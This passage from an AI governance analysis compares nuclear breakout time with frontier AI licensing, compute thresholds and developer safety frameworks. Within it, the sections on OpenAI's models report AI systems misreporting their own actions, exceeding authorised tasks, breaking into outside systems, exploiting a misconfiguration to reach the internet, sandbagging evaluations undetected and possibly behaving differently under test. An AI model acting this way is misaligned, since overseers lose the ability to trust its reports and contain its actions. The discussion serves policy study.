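Cost would stop a developer from serving every customer this way, but a developer might still be able to afford it for the few important tasks needed to design a weapon or improve its next model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicts that the earliest threat will come from somebody who uses a very large multiple, such as 100,000, on a few important tasks. Developers are also quickly finding ways to use larger multiples before the gains level off.

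Capability gains from extra run-time computation are harder for inspectors to detect than a forbidden training run because they leave no trace in the model. Enriching uranium from 5 to 90 per cent changes the material, and a sample would show it, but a model's weights stay the same when it runs with 1,000 times its usual computation. If regulators test the model only at the settings customers use, they will miss what the developer could do with it at higher settings. Under a capability limit, a developer's breakout time could therefore be close to zero even if its model had passed every test.

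### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A developer that finished a forbidden model could run copies of it across its whole fleet on the same day, because each copy needs only storage and chips to run on. A state with one crude device would still need several more kilograms of plutonium for each bomb it added to its arsenal. If anyone released the model's weights, it would spread cheaply. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts this with the rare materials and complex plants that nuclear fission requires. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can now compress capabilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

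One training run can also serve many uses, and customers pay for the most capable model the law allows. Every developer therefore has a good commercial reason to keep large numbers of chips and models just under the threshold. Carlson's sign of a hedge, a programme without a convincing economic reason, would rarely distinguish an AI developer that was hedging from an ordinary business.

Doubling a developer's chips roughly halves the time it needs to reach a compute limit, whereas more plutonium would not bring Japan any closer to a first bomb. Gan calculates how this could affect a pause between two countries when one starts six months behind. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. If both sides kept the agreement, that would fall to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, because both countries would keep installing chips while the gap between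 their models stayed the same.

Gan's figures depend on his assumption that compute doubles every six months and on targets taken from a scenario, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If a developer's chips doubled at that rate, the time it needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from 29 days to about a week after one year.

Training methods also improve, while the physics of a bomb stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms would drop below 3 kilograms after one year and below 1 kilogram after two. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

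A fixed compute limit therefore becomes weaker each year, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it regularly. Keeping the permitted capability constant would mean lowering the limit. But Epoch AI has found that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow, and that regulators would have to raise the threshold to avoid this. The right change depends on the threshold's purpose. It should rise if it triggers paperwork for the largest models of the day, and fall if it is meant to keep everybody away from a dangerous capability.

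Some supporters of a pause also argue that nuclear progress is linear, because each kilogram of enriched uranium takes the same work as the last, while AI progress accelerates, because developers use each model to help build the next.

The claim about uranium is true of quantity, since enriching enough uranium for a second bomb takes about as much work as for the first. It is wrong about enriching uranium to weapon grade, which determines breakout time. Most of that work comes early, and uranium at 20 per cent has already had 92 per cent of it, as the enrichment calculation for Iran showed.

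The claim about AI is plausible but harder to establish. In Gan's model, research becomes ten times as productive as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, this advance takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. These figures follow from his assumptions, not from measurements. He also assumes diminishing returns, so that four times as much research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Whether AI research accelerates in practice depends on which effect is stronger.

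If he is right, the last stage is short for both technologies, but for different reasons. Centrifuges spin at the same speed throughout, but less uranium-238 is left to remove as the uranium becomes more enriched, so engineers can calculate the remaining time in advance. A better AI model might speed up the research by an amount nobody can calculate beforehand. A regulator could therefore set a one-year breakout time for enrichment with some confidence, but the same target for AI would need a wide margin for error.

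### How researchers use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of both technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use nuclear failures as warnings, or point to the 1946 plan for international control to show that governments have taken radical ideas seriously.

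The comparison is weakest when people use it as a template. Many proposals call for an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses that Hatz reviewed stress the model's limits, including the IAEA's own difficulty with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies, and the difficulty of monitoring software. Most scholars also reject the term "arms race" for AI competition, because AI has many uses outside weapons. Popular writing is less careful. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AI in 2024, and that an American energy secretary later called the AI race a second Manhattan Project.

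Hatz reports findings on verification and secrecy that bear on latency. Some researchers think inspectors could verify limits on AI about as well as they have verified nuclear limits if they focus on hardware. Others see the case for controlling chips as governments control uranium, but warn that chips are harder to detect and that released model weights could undermine the whole approach. On secrecy, Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its security, and one work in her review concludes that ideas would leak from AI projects at a similar rate. A regulator should therefore not assume that a developer's methods will stay inside the company.

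Hatz's review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so writers who dismissed the comparison outright were less likely to qualify. Her conclusion that the comparison is useful partly reflects this selection bias. She acknowledges that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check what different choices would have produced, and that AI may change faster than researchers can work out which part of that history applies.

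## How close do today's AI developers come to their own thresholds?

No government yet licenses frontier AI developers, so the evidence on how they would behave near a prohibited threshold is only by analogy. Most of the thresholds they approach today are ones they set themselves. A developer that crosses one must add safeguards, but it may keep the model. These cases are evidence of how quickly developers reach a threshold and how well anyone can tell when they have, but not of whether a developer would stop at a threshold its licence forbade it to cross.

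### What the companies' thresholds trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability and has two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people |
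| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully |

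OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in either of the first two categories, and it must protect any High model against theft during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

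These rules do not require OpenAI to stay below a threshold or delete a model that has passed one. They are more like nuclear safeguards, which increase with the amount of plutonium a state holds, than like the ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons in Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of new evaluations. It designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September.

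OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra attacked a hardened web browser with a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

OpenAI did slow its work, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. But smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that it had specified adequate safeguards for that work, and under its own rules nobody outside the company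 decides whether it had.

The safeguards restrict access to a capability that remains in the model's weights. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, it refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers, while lawfully selling the rest of the model.

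This distinction did not keep Critical models rare. On 27 October, eight weeks after Astra's designation, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released a second Critical model. OpenAI released Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in two of its products, and to developers, at half the price of the model it replaced. Terra kept the protections built for Astra. OpenAI's example of work for Terra was copying invoice details into accounting software.

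A developer evidently does not stop at a threshold that only triggers safeguards. This is little evidence of whether it would respect a ban, since no rule prohibited OpenAI from going further. But it does suggest that commercial demand would push a licensed developer right up to a prohibited threshold, since an ordinary office product has already passed the safeguards threshold.

### A model kept in reserve

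On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and had gone beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the model after pretraining, before the training that shapes how it behaves.

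This is the nearest parallel so far to a retained stock of plutonium. The developer has finished an expensive stage of production, has decided not to use the result for now, and can return to it later. The parallel is weaker on motive, because OpenAI held the model back because of its conduct and had not reached a limit on capability. It is also weaker on accounting, because Japan publishes its plutonium holdings to the kilogram, while the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

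Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that development must also be safe inside the company, but that for models shipped to users "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" (CNBC, quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). In November the company described three stages in a model's life: research in sealed environments, use by its own staff, and release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It sets no general limit on how long a model may stay at an earlier stage, much as the plutonium guidelines set no limit on how long plutonium may be held before it goes into a reactor.

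OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Such a pause delays the next model, but the developer keeps its chips, staff and weights and can resume at any time.

### How close AI research is to automating itself

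Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the second of which concerns novel weapons. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, had passed the first but not the second. The judgement does not include the model's distance from either threshold, because the thresholds have no common unit like kilograms or SWU.

AI research is easier to put numbers on. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, as a standard formula from computing shows. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed, then:

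speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

With s at 0.26, even an AI that finished its share instantly would make the whole process only 1.35 times as fast. An AI that worked five times as fast as people would make it 1.26 times as fast. To double the pace, an instant AI would have to take over half the work. These figures are rough, because the formula treats the work as a fixed sequence of tasks and an AI can lead a task without doing it alone. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

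By the same formula, the pace of progress could change late and then quickly. The limit is a factor of two at a share of 50 per cent, five at 80 per cent and ten at 90 per cent. An outsider who watched only the pace would see little change until the share was already high. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and another rise of that size would bring it to about half.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has two tests, one of which can be confirmed only after months of faster progress. That test is whether AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation, so a company that waited three months to confirm that pace would have trained about three more generations by then. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading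 one, a research agent better than any human scientist, which is harder to define.

### Whether anyone can measure nearness

A regulator that wants to keep developers a certain distance from a threshold needs to know how far away they are. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, but did not consider the figures robust.

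The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings. If time horizons double every four months, a rate close to recent estimates, that is about a year and a half of progress. Under a licence that forbade any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, Sol would comply by the first two readings and be far over the limit by the third. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant have measurement errors of only about 1 per cent.

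Tests can also be too easy to measure how capable a model is, because a perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on that test too, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

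A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which weakens reassuring results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, according to the newsletter Transformer. In one OpenAI test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or better at recognising the test.

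Models can also hide their capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it instructed the model to do so, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who suspect underperformance should find a way round it or, failing that, assume a conservative upper bound. That is sensible for safety, but if every developer chose its own upper bound, their distances from a common threshold would not be comparable.

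OpenAI has proposed a shared yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small chunks called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Perplexity is:

perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A lower figure means better prediction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can hardly compare their figures. One reason is that they divide text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that the −ln terms add up to 200 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens, L is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the second splits it into 80, L is 2.5 and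 its perplexity is about 12.2, even though both predict the passage equally well.

Laboratories could remove that discrepancy by agreeing on a fixed text and counting per character. But Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

A developer's distance from a threshold also depends on what anyone else can already download. By recent estimates, the best open-weight models, which are publicly downloadable, trail the best closed models by about four months. If that average held for cyber capability, anyone could download a model comparable to Astra around the beginning of 2027. It may not hold, because it measures general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly. Still, if a capability will be public in four months, a regulator cannot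 keep licensed developers a year away from it.

Outsiders often learn late about incidents at AI developers. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026 and that Australia heard of it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. The breach was an accident during testing, not a breakout, and OpenAI apologised for how it responded. But if a government relied on developers to report a forbidden training run, a similar delay would leave it little or no warning, because the run might take only a month.

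### What the law requires

Several laws now cover frontier developers. The table shows how three of them treat models that a developer holds but has not released.

| Law | Main duties | Models held but not released |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market |
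| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, publish a report with each new model | Large developers must assess the risks of internal use and send the state summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | No ceiling on capability |

None of the three restricts how capable a model a developer may hold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers who pass that figure take on extra duties and are not prohibited from having the model. The European Commission can fine a developer, restrict a model's sale or recall it from the market, but the developer would still have the weights. A voluntary code of practice goes further than the act by asking signatories to manage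 risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

California comes closest to regulating latency. Its law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. These developers must define the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities and explain how they manage the risks of models used only inside the company. This resembles a state's duty under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to declare its nuclear material. But inspectors check declarations made under the treaty, while California mostly relies on the developer's account, with penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report dangers.

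The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than California's in one respect, because it would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban covered only deployment, so a developer could still have trained such a model and kept it.

OpenAI covers its legal duties under the Californian law and the EU code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on the compute thresholds in those laws. OpenAI's own rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds. The Preparedness Framework contains the only provision in either document that has led OpenAI to call a model Critical, so the rule that comes closest to halting development is one that OpenAI wrote and can change.

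### Rules that their owners can change

Anthropic has already weakened a commitment of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, it used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning is understandable, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But frontier developers are usually close together, so the change excuses Anthropic from pausing in the situation where the original promise mattered most.

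A company can still pause voluntarily. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI complained that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage without its knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, in the same month that its model Astra neared the Critical threshold. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI did introduce monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computation used by the activity it covers, but the company was still changing its rules while approaching the threshold they cover.

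California lets a large developer change its safety framework without advance notice, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give notice before it leaves. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days after making it.

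## What would a licensing regime gain or lose by accepting latency?

If governments set a prohibited threshold for AI, they would have to decide whether to also limit how close a developer may come to it. Forbidding only the crossing, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons, would mean accepting latency.

### Peaceful use in return for inspection

The main nuclear argument for accepting latency is that few states would have joined the treaty and let inspectors in if it had barred them from using nuclear technology peacefully. Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 members in the IAEA. An AI regime could similarly let developers train and sell strong models if they open their data centres to inspection. If the rules kept licensees far below what they could build, some might move to a country without them, and inspectors would lose sight of those developers.

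The nuclear record supports this only in part. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 to get American nuclear cooperation, so some countries accept stricter terms when the reward is large enough. Access to the best AI chips would give AI regulators a large reward to offer. By Belfield's account, companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain for these chips, and a developer that lost access would have few other places to buy them.

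However, inspection may be riskier for AI developers than it was for the nuclear industry. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that states accepted nuclear inspectors partly because a visit to a power station revealed little about their conventional forces. Checking a general-purpose AI model could expose its algorithms, its training data and how an army uses it. They conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail, and would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that made military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

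Belfield thinks inspectors can learn enough from the chips. In one method he describes, an inspector sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. The response time shows whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run or with serving customers, so the inspector would have to compare the result with what the operator had declared.

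Who is right depends on whether the regime limits training compute or capability. Chip checks could enforce a limit on training compute without exposing many secrets. A limit on capability requires testers to work with the model itself, which brings back the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But developers can more easily get round the compute limit, by giving a permitted model more computation at run time.

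Accepting latency could also keep it visible. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed, and that a fast, transparent race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage, another contributor, sees the speed itself as the danger, because competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Inspecting latent developers would address Kreps's concern but do little about Brundage's.

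### Where Belfield sets the limits

Belfield's 2024 proposal is the most detailed version of permitted but inspected development. At first, developers would have to notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, like nuclear power station operators, they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually approve each run in advance, much as they approve rocket launches. They could also block a model's release if independent tests did not show that it was safe enough.

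A proposed International AI Agency, the counterpart of the IAEA, would set common standards and check that companies and states kept them. It would also promote the benefits of AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large numbers of the best chips to any state that failed to meet the standards.

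In Belfield's scheme, runs above 10²⁶ FLOP trigger scrutiny, and he expects this threshold to rise so that it always catches only a few of the largest runs. Regulators could refuse a run if they were not satisfied that its risks were low. The chips agreement would forbid "excessively risky" runs, but he does not say how much risk is excessive, and he names no capability that every developer must stay below. Breakout under his rules would mean starting a run without approval.

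A developer in good standing would already have the chips for such a run, because compliance would give it the right to buy them. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar effect. Japan's good standing helped it get the foreign services and the American consent that its plutonium programme needed.

Belfield's main penalty is to cut off the supply of new chips, which he argues nobody can usefully stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. That is a serious threat to a company trying to keep up with its competitors, but a weaker one to a company trying to cross a fixed threshold. A developer with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, even a year after losing access to new chips. If its training methods became three times as efficient in that year, it could match the capability of the earlier run in about ten days. Similarly, a uranium embargo would shut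 Japan's reactors but leave its plutonium in place. Belfield also suggests chips that stop working without a regularly renewed certificate, which would close this gap for any chips built that way.

Belfield's most ambitious proposed institution would put private developers further from the frontier. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train the largest models together. The best chips would go to this project first, perhaps one day exclusively, and private developers would buy them once the project moved to the next generation. Belfield compares the project to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched fuel to power stations, an arrangement close to the American plan of 1946. Companies would have less latency, but the joint project would have a great deal. He expects the American government to make most of the project's decisions. He concedes that going from perhaps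 four frontier projects to one would concentrate power, and wants Congress and the courts to oversee the project.

Two of his assumptions matter for latency. He expects progress to keep coming mainly from larger training runs, and says his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites replaced them. Reinforcement learning and run-time computation already account for some recent gains, and his compute threshold would catch these less reliably. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA didn't settle on a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. OpenAI's models took seven months to go from reaching its High cyber threshold to reaching its Critical one. If governments accept latency on the promise of inspections, they may have to live with it for years before the inspections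 begin.

### Knowledge, research and rivals who can answer

Another argument for accepting latency is that nobody can withdraw knowledge of centrifuges or training methods. Some latency is therefore unavoidable, but regulators can still limit how much. They can decide whether a team that knows how to train a prohibited model also has the chips to do it within a month.

Research on safety and defence may need strong models too. Testers can hardly learn how near-threshold models deceive their overseers without having one, and companies that defend computer networks want models that can find flaws before attackers do. The consultants of 1946 wanted the inspecting authority, and nobody else, to do dangerous research. Their reasoning supports giving near-threshold models to a few institutions that study them, but not letting every licensee keep one.

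The remaining argument is that several developers near the line would deter each other, since the others could quickly match anyone who crossed it. The 1946 plan relied on this when it proposed to spread dangerous plants among nations. A simple calculation shows how far the idea works for AI. Suppose that every developer has the same breakout time b, and that the others discover a cheat's run after a delay d and start their own at once. The cheat finishes at time b and the others finish at d + b, so:

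cheat's lead = (d + b) − b = d

regulator's warning time = b − d

If b is 29 days and d is 10, the cheat leads by 10 days and the regulator has 19 days to stop the run. If the regime had stretched everyone's breakout time to 9.5 months, the cheat would still lead by 10 days, but the regulator would have about nine months. More latency for everyone reduces warning time without shortening the cheat's lead, because it speeds up the cheat as much as those who respond.

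The result changes if breakout times differ. If a developer outside the regime needs 29 days and every licensee needs 9.5 months, the outsider's lead grows to about nine months. The argument is therefore much stronger against limits that bind only some developers than against limits that bind them all. In either case, other developers would respond to one forbidden model by building several more, which helps little if the models are dangerous no matter who has them.

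### What acceptance would cost

The most familiar objection is that a breakout may finish before anyone can respond. AI regulators have one advantage over the IAEA here, because a government can order a data centre on its own territory to switch off. If it noticed a month-long training run after a week, it would have three weeks to make a decision that might take a day. The objection is therefore weaker for a compute limit enforced against a company. It remains strong for a capability limit, which a developer might pass within a day by using extra run-time computation.

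A licensee might also leave. A company cannot withdraw from national law on three months' notice, as a state can from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it could move its staff and model weights abroad. Its chips would be harder to move, and Belfield's chips agreement would deny new ones to any country that offered refuge. He judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making advanced chips without foreign suppliers. If China becomes able to do so, a licensee's threat to leave will be more credible.

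Developers are more likely to stay in the regime and press for a higher threshold. The nuclear threshold is hard to move because a device either explodes or does not, but a figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP is a convention that governments can revise. Some governments would have honest reasons to raise it as more models reached it, and developers with finished models just below it would benefit immediately. Industry has influenced this kind of decision before. In the 1990s, as Belfield recalls, American drug companies lobbied against a protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

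Each developer may also want the option of crossing the prohibited threshold because the others have it. This effect is hard to find among states, since the number with enrichment or reprocessing plants stayed about the same for four decades. Companies don't need to suspect one another to behave this way, because competition for customers already pushes them towards the threshold. If the regime tolerated latency, it would probably become normal in the industry within a product cycle or two.

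The last objection has no real nuclear counterpart. Plutonium in a guarded store does nothing until somebody takes it out, while a model just under the threshold is a working system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had set out to cross a threshold. Thieves could also copy a model's weights. Belfield writes that protecting them against states would involve vetting employees' finances and relationships, using windowless secure rooms and banning personal devices. Because these measures would slow research and drive staff away, he doubts that companies would adopt them unless governments required all their competitors to do the same.

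### Why governments accept Japan's latency

Other governments tolerate Japan's plutonium because of its clean inspection record and four other conditions, which AI developers would meet only in part. The table also covers the states that host the largest developers, because a state could break out as well as a company.

| What reassures others about Japan | A licensed company | The United States or China as host |
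|---|---|---|
| American protection reduces its need for a bomb | Has no protector against competitors | Has no protector and relies on its own forces |
| Governors, power companies and voters could obstruct a weapons programme | Staff may object or leak, but investors usually gain from faster progress | Legislatures, courts and the press may obstruct it in a democracy |
| It publishes plutonium accounts that inspectors check | Could publish accounts of its chips, but hardly of copied weights | Could do so only by admitting foreign inspectors |
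| A breach would endanger its fuel imports and its alliance | Could lose its licence and chips, and its managers could face prison | Others could impose sanctions or attack, at great risk |

American protection probably matters most in Japan's case, and a company has nothing like it. Japan can do without a bomb as long as it believes that the United States would defend it, whereas a developer would have to believe that no competitor will get a forbidden model. Only the regime could give developers that confidence, by enforcing the limit on all of them, so tolerance of one licensee's latency depends on how well regulators control the others. OpenAI's complaint in September 2026 that it had paused without knowing its competitors' standards suggests that developers do not yet have this confidence.

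Internal opposition is also weaker in a company than in a country, because few people could block a decision. A chief executive might need only a few colleagues and a month to cross the threshold. Open accounting is easier to arrange, though. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). But the registry would leave out the models, so it would be like accounting for Japan's centrifuges but not its plutonium.

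A licensed AI company may be easier to deter from a breach than Japan, because its government can seize its chips and prosecute its managers, and nobody has that power over Japan's government. It is less certain that a government would use these powers against a large developer. Belfield points out that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the main American share index, and that no administration would want to cause a crash. A company's shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does, so the threat of closure may not outweigh what the company could gain from a breach.

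### The company and its host

Power companies own much of Japan's plutonium, yet other governments worry about what the Japanese government might do with it. They would have the same worry about the government of a country that hosts an AI developer. A licence issued by a national regulator could stop a company from breaking out against its government's wishes. It could not stop the government from using the company's chips, staff and models to break out itself, and the inspectors would then work for the state that was cheating. The United States already has some legal means to do this. Belfield notes that the Defense Production Act is built around making companies complete government orders before any others.

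International inspection would cover the host country as well as the company. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, while a competing proposal for an International AI Organization would certify whole countries. But Belfield thinks his agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of fears of espionage and Chinese objections to the export controls on chips. It would then inspect host countries that Washington already trusts and leave out the rivalry between the United States and China, which matters most.

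Japan's case is therefore a better guide to a developer in Britain or South Korea than to one in the United States or China. Like Japan, Britain or South Korea would depend on American protection, and would need imported chips much as Japan needs imported uranium. The United States and China don't depend on another state for protection.

### Threats of sabotage in place of trust

Some writers expect the leading powers to restrain each other with threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which countries keep their AI below a dangerous level because rivals would otherwise sabotage their projects. Barnett and Scher compare it to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors. The attacks could begin with hacking or corrupted training data and escalate to the destruction of data centres and chip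 plants. The regime requires no agreement between states, and if the threat works nobody has to carry it out. Barnett and Scher cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

Their main condition is that rivals must detect and stop a dangerous project before it finishes, and the same condition limits safeguards. They add that the leading developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage them. Since the top two of RAND's five security levels are meant to stop states, developers would have to stop improving their security at about the third. That conflicts with the case for protecting near-threshold models from theft by anyone.

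Barnett and Scher favour an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI over relying on sabotage. They rate sabotage's risk of war as high, and warn that the victim may learn from each attack how to block the next, until no method of sabotage works. Even a stable balance would not stop countries from building models that escape human control. They rate a halt as low risk for war, misuse and loss of control, though hard to bring about.

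Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that a precise red line makes a threat more believable but also shows a rival how close it can safely come, a problem that bears directly on latency. Vague threats might keep rivals further away, though they are easier to misread. He adds that threats of retaliation deter little if an attacker expects to stay anonymous, and that a state losing the race might gladly lose its own AI projects if its rival lost its projects too. A state could leave its data centres exposed to reassure others, but it would give up the defences that discourage an attack. Doing so would also be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own many scattered sites.

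In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even very capable AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike or block every means of delivering a bomb. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion and has less reason to sabotage its rival's data centres. Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and they may believe it can defeat their deterrent.

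The bombing of Iran is the nearest test, and it is not encouraging. It destroyed plants, but inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium. Sabotage of AI projects could likewise drive them into hidden or hardened sites, and the regime depends on being able to monitor them. Barnett and Scher suggest more monitoring, modelled on the Open Skies treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory. They also suggest dismantling some data centres and chip plants to lengthen breakout times, which they compare to the scrapping of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Threats of sabotage would therefore work best alongside limits on latency, and would not replace those limits as intended.

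### Which arguments depend on breakout time

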